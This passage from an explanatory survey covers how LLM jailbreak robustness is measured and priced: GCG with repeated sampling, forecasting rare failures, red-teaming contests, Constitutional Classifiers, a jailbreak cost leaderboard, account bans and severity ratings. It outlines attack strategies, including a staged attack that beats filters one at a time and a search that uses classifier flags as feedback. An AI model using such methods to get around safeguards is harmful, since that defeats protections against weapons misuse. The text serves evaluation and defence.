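One step of GCG takes as much computation as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens each. Replacing some of the search with extra answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, and could match the original attacks' success rates with as little as a hundredth of the computation. The table shows how often GCG succeeded after 250 steps on 100 harmful requests.

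| Model | One answer per request | 50 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to refuse even after a harmful opening | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, a defence that acts on activations | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 when the attacker can sample only one answer, but less robust when the attacker can sample 50. The two defended models look almost equally robust with one answer but differ widely with 50. Anyone ranking models therefore needs to state how many answers the attacker may sample.

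The search mainly made refusals less common and hardly changed how harmful the answers were when the model did not refuse. For most of the attacks tested, later prompts were little better than the first, so some of their reported success may have come from making more attempts. A judge model scored the answers, so sampling more of them also gave the judge more chances to wrongly mark one as harmful. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

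### Forecasting failures from a small test

A clean test of 3,000 prompts can't rule out failures that happen less than once in 1,000 prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, get more information from each prompt. They estimate the probability that a single sampled answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour, even if the model refused during the test. If the behaviour is one exact answer, they can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling a million answers. For $n$ prompts with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once is

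$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A few unusually dangerous prompts often account for much of this risk. Each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful response, and $Q(n)$ is the value that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that $-\log Q(n)$ tends to shrink by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten most dangerous prompts in a test and extrapolate to larger $n$.

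For example, suppose that the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million ($10^{-6}$) chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 ($10^{-4}$) chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance for the most dangerous prompt |
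|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The researchers tested the method on prompts, written by a language model, that asked for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

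A developer could use such forecasts to decide whether a model is safe enough to release to millions of ordinary users. They are much less useful against a determined attacker, because they rely on later prompts being the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt.

### Timing people

Researchers can also measure effort by how long people take to find a failure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a study run and funded by Redwood Research. Their system added a sentence to a story, and a classifier filtered out sentences in which a character got hurt. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss. Some had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

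| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

An ordinary test could not have detected this improvement. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 ordinary examples both before and after adversarial training.

The times also depend on who is searching and what they count as a failure. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the more robust classifiers. In their own attacks, the researchers found more obvious injuries. Adversarial training doubled the time an attack took, but someone with the tool still needed less than half an hour.

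The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported a much larger increase for chat models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The Institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject, so an attacker doesn't need to start again for each question. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

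### Filters around the model

Jailbreaks now take longer to find partly because developers no longer rely on the chat model alone to refuse. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which are models separate from the chat model. One checks the user's message, and another checks the chat model's output as it is written and can stop the answer partway through. To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a list of allowed and forbidden content, which a language model used to generate examples.

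Invited attackers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in an early version without finding one, but that version refused too many harmless requests. A revised version cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

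Anthropic then offered prizes to anyone who could get the revised system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out \$55,000. The universal jailbreak probably took far fewer than 3,700 hours to find, since that total includes the time spent by everyone who failed.

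Anthropic's successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because a harmful answer can look harmless on its own. A check that takes little computation screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system needed a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours testing it. Anthropic itself ran the tests of both this system and its predecessor.

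Several safeguards together can be much stronger than one. If a chat model, an input filter and an output filter each miss one attack in 10, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But a disguised request may get past several of them at once. An attacker who can tell which safeguard blocked an attempt can also defeat them one at a time, in about 30 attempts (10 for each) instead of 1,000. In 2025, Ian McKenzie and colleagues used a staged attack of this kind against a chat model with two filters, and it succeeded on 71% of harmful requests.

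### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the study in June and July 2026, and its announcement doesn't name a funder. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker chose.

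A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped those that worked on fewer than half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
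|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than \$14,000 |

One in 16 random combinations worked on Grok 4.5. For the two strongest models, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 330 on the success rate, but the true rate could be zero. The \$14,000 is a lower bound on the cost for an attacker who searches this way. A different kind of search might cost less. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, though they say such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models.

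The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that \$58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject. But the report requires an attack to succeed in only one subject, and most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in just one. An attack for cyber requests alone cost \$24.

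The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the automatic scoring had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the cost is for getting an answer that looks useful but may be wrong.

Despite these limits, the differences between models are too large to dismiss. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, such progress has made Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, fairly optimistic, after years of doubt, that developers can contain the worst misuse.

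### Breaks within a set number of attempts

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup that runs its own tests and public contests, covers newer models. It estimates the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. As of December 2026, the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would raise the chemical figures to 19% and 59%, but the earlier results for repeated sampling suggest such calculations can be badly wrong.

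Gray Swan directly measured how often prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica, the attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia.

A success rate per attempt can combine the difficulty of finding an attack with the ease of repeating one. In a contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of the messages. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, a participant who sent the average number, about 1,260, would almost certainly have succeeded, though many people may have sent only a few before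 giving up. Those who succeeded did so 133 times each on average, probably because they reused what had worked.

It is hard to tell from such contests whether models have improved. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* records a 2025 contest in which attackers succeeded in 1.45% of chats with the most robust model and 2.42% of chats with GPT-4o. These rates look similar to those from November 2026, but the tasks and models were different, and the later rates were per message rather than per chat.

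### What a provider can do between attempts

In the standard threat model for images, the network never changes and nobody sees the attacker's failed attempts. A company that runs a chat model on its own servers can watch for suspicious queries, ban the accounts that send them and change the system after an attack.

Bans can raise the cost of an attack even if each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. Suppose that every attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then succeeds before the ban only one time in six:

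$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.05}\approx 17\% .$$

If a new account costs \$10, the attacker spends an average of \$60 on accounts for each success. But a provider can't make bans much more likely without harming honest users. With 10 million conversations a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would make 1,000 mistakes a day.

Monitoring many queries together may reveal attacks that look harmless one query at a time. In 2026, Xander Davies and colleagues published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback it requires is whether the classifier flagged each attempt. The finished attack is hard to detect in a single conversation, but the search for it triggers many flags, so the researchers recommend also monitoring across conversations.

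According to ITPro, OpenAI bans accounts with suspicious activity, hires outside testers and has planned a system to limit some access to trusted partners. It has also worked with US and UK government institutes to test its safeguards against biological misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

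A ban or a fix may come too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. These measures are most useful against attackers who need many attempts or want to keep using a model.

### Why the price can fall

Someone who copies an attack pays to use it but not to find it. If 1,000 people use an attack that cost \$14,000 to find, the search cost averages \$14 per person. A provider can block the published prompt, but attackers may still be able to adapt its method. When FAR.AI's researchers built their test, they expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers had blocked them, so they wrote new versions that used the same methods.

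Better models could also make skilled attacks cheaper. In FAR.AI's test, 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. If a language model could choose combinations as well as the expert, anyone with access to it could get a similar result. Alexander Panfilov and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models are better attackers, and that their success depends on how capable they are relative to the target. An older model that stays in use may therefore become cheaper to attack even if it doesn't change, while newer targets may improve as fast as the attackers.

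An open-weight model loses much of the protection described here, because its users can alter it and run it without outside filters or monitoring. The developer can't ban them or fix a copy they have already downloaded. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests for their test.

An attacker who doesn't care which model provides the answer will choose the capable model that is cheapest to break. If Grok 4.5 can do the job, the attacker needs about \$58, regardless of how much it costs to break Claude Fable 5. A high attack cost therefore protects only against misuse that requires the better-defended model's capabilities.

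### Rating a single jailbreak

Some organisations rate jailbreaks by severity, because two that cost the same to find can do very different amounts of damage. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of 10:

$$10\,(0.25V+0.15M+0.3R+0.3F).$$

Here $V$ and $M$ are the shares of companies and models affected, $R$ is the share of subjects an attacker can adapt the method to, and $F$ is the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has a fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. The formula doesn't measure how hard the jailbreak was to find or whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

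The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, included both in a draft rating system for cyberattacks in November 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the system's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
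| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how high or low the rating can be. Even a jailbreak that anyone can use gets a low rating if it only helps with something an attacker could already do with other tools. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar system for Claude Fable 5 in July.

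The Forum's baseline moves as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026 without becoming less harmful. The companies that founded the Forum sell models whose jailbreaks the system would rate, so they have an interest in where the Forum sets the baseline. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.
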